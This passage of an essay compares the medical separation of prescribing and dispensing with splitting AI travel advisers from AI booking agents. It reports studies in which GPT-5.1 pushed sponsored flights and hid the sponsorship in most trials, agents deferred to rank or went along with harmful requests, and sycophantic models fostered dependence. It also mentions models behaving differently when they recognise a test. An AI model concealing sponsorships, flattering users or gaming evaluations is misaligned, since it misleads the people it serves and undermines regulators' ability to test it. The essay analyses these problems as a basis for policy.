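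Somebody also has to replace the lost income, as South Korea and Taiwan did by raising doctors' fees. Replacing ChatGPT's advertising revenue of August 2026 would have cost less than a dollar a year per weekly user, but the figure was growing fast, and OpenAI uses ads to support a free service for people who may not want to pay at all.

### Would the executor object?

A pharmacy that depends on one clinic's prescriptions has a lot to lose by questioning the clinic's doctor. An executor that gets all its bookings from one adviser would be in a similar position. Although the software has no job to lose, its owner could lose customers, and could train it to be agreeable to keep them.

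AI agents may also defer to one another without any such pressure. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study that gave AI agents different ranks and looked for cases in which they put rank ahead of the facts or went along with harmful requests. One researcher, Anvesh Rao Vijjini, says the models copy the way people of different rank talk to each other. An executor might therefore check more carefully if its instructions did not present the adviser as its superior.

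Even a confident agent that carries out a booking can check it only against the information it has. It can notice a wrong date, a misspelled name or a price above the traveller's limit. But if it sees only the chosen flight, it cannot tell whether a cheaper one existed, just as a pharmacist who has not examined the patient can seldom tell whether a drug is unnecessary. An agent that sees the whole list of flights and comments on it is acting as a second adviser.

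That is risky if the executor has a sponsor of its own. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it, so the model was in effect an executor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on the user and the setting. The models misstated no facts about the flights, but when they raised the alternative, they hid the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. South Korea's law stopped pharmacists from prescribing as well as doctors from dispensing, and a rule for AI agents would likewise need to stop executors from advising as well as advisers from executing.

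The executor could also earn the margin without giving any advice. If several websites sell the same flight and the executor chooses among them, it can pick the one that pays it most. Something similar happened in Japan, where pharmacies now earn the margin and have no reason to prefer the cheaper of two generics.

### A bias that nobody pays for

Doctors who no longer profit from the drugs they prescribe have one less reason to overprescribe. An AI adviser may have no such motive and still give biased advice because of its training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* studies how a model's hidden preference for some sources over others affects what it shows to users. *LLM Biases* (2026) discusses models that favour items because of their place in a list or their popularity. A model might recommend the $1,350 flight just because it is listed first. Separating the adviser's income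 from its advice would not change that. The GPT-5.1 experts who meant to cheat for no gain also suggest that removing an incentive may not be enough.

Training and instructions can also correct an AI adviser more directly than any payment rule can correct a doctor. A single sentence about fairness removed most of the cheating in Erlei and Meub's markets. An AI adviser is also much easier to test than a doctor. The Beijing experiment needed a summer of hospital visits, whereas Wu and colleagues could put the same request to each model hundreds of times, changing only the sponsor or the user. Regulators could run these tests on every new version, though the results would be less reliable if the model behaved differently when it recognized a test.

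### Two copies of one model

A pharmacist and a doctor have different training, so they tend to make different mistakes, but an AI adviser and executor may be copies of the same model. As an invented example, suppose the adviser misreads the date in 10 of every 1,000 bookings. An executor built on a different model might miss 1 of those 10 errors, while a copy of the adviser might miss 8 because it misreads the same web pages in the same way. Drexler asks for diverse and independent evaluators for this reason, but his proposal allows large models in every role, so it does not rule out using the same model twice.

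Using different models to advise and to act takes little effort, and dividing the two jobs is also easier for AI agents than for doctors. One AI agent can pass a booking to another in seconds, so there would be almost none of the inconvenience that made separation unpopular in South Korea.

### Influence without a sale

An adviser can gain from the traveller without selling her anything. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers optimize language models for the user's approval of the next reply. They cite evidence that sycophantic models, which tell people what they want to hear, make users more dependent on them. An adviser trained this way might praise the traveller's plan to spend her savings on the trip. It earns no commission and has no stake in which flight she chooses, but it has learned to give answers that keep her coming back.

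Doctors also want patients to return, so this is partly an old problem. It matters more for AI agents because the usual remedy can make it worse. If the user is the overseer, approval-based training rewards the adviser for pleasing her. Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies offer at least one widely available mode that users could switch on and that serves long-term well-being instead.

Drexler's main worry, an AI system that pursues goals of its own, is a harder problem. An adviser that cannot act can still influence everything the traveller and the executor do on its advice. Removing its ability to book stops it from acting without the traveller's consent, but doesn't make its advice honest. Her consent also protects her less as she relies more on the adviser.
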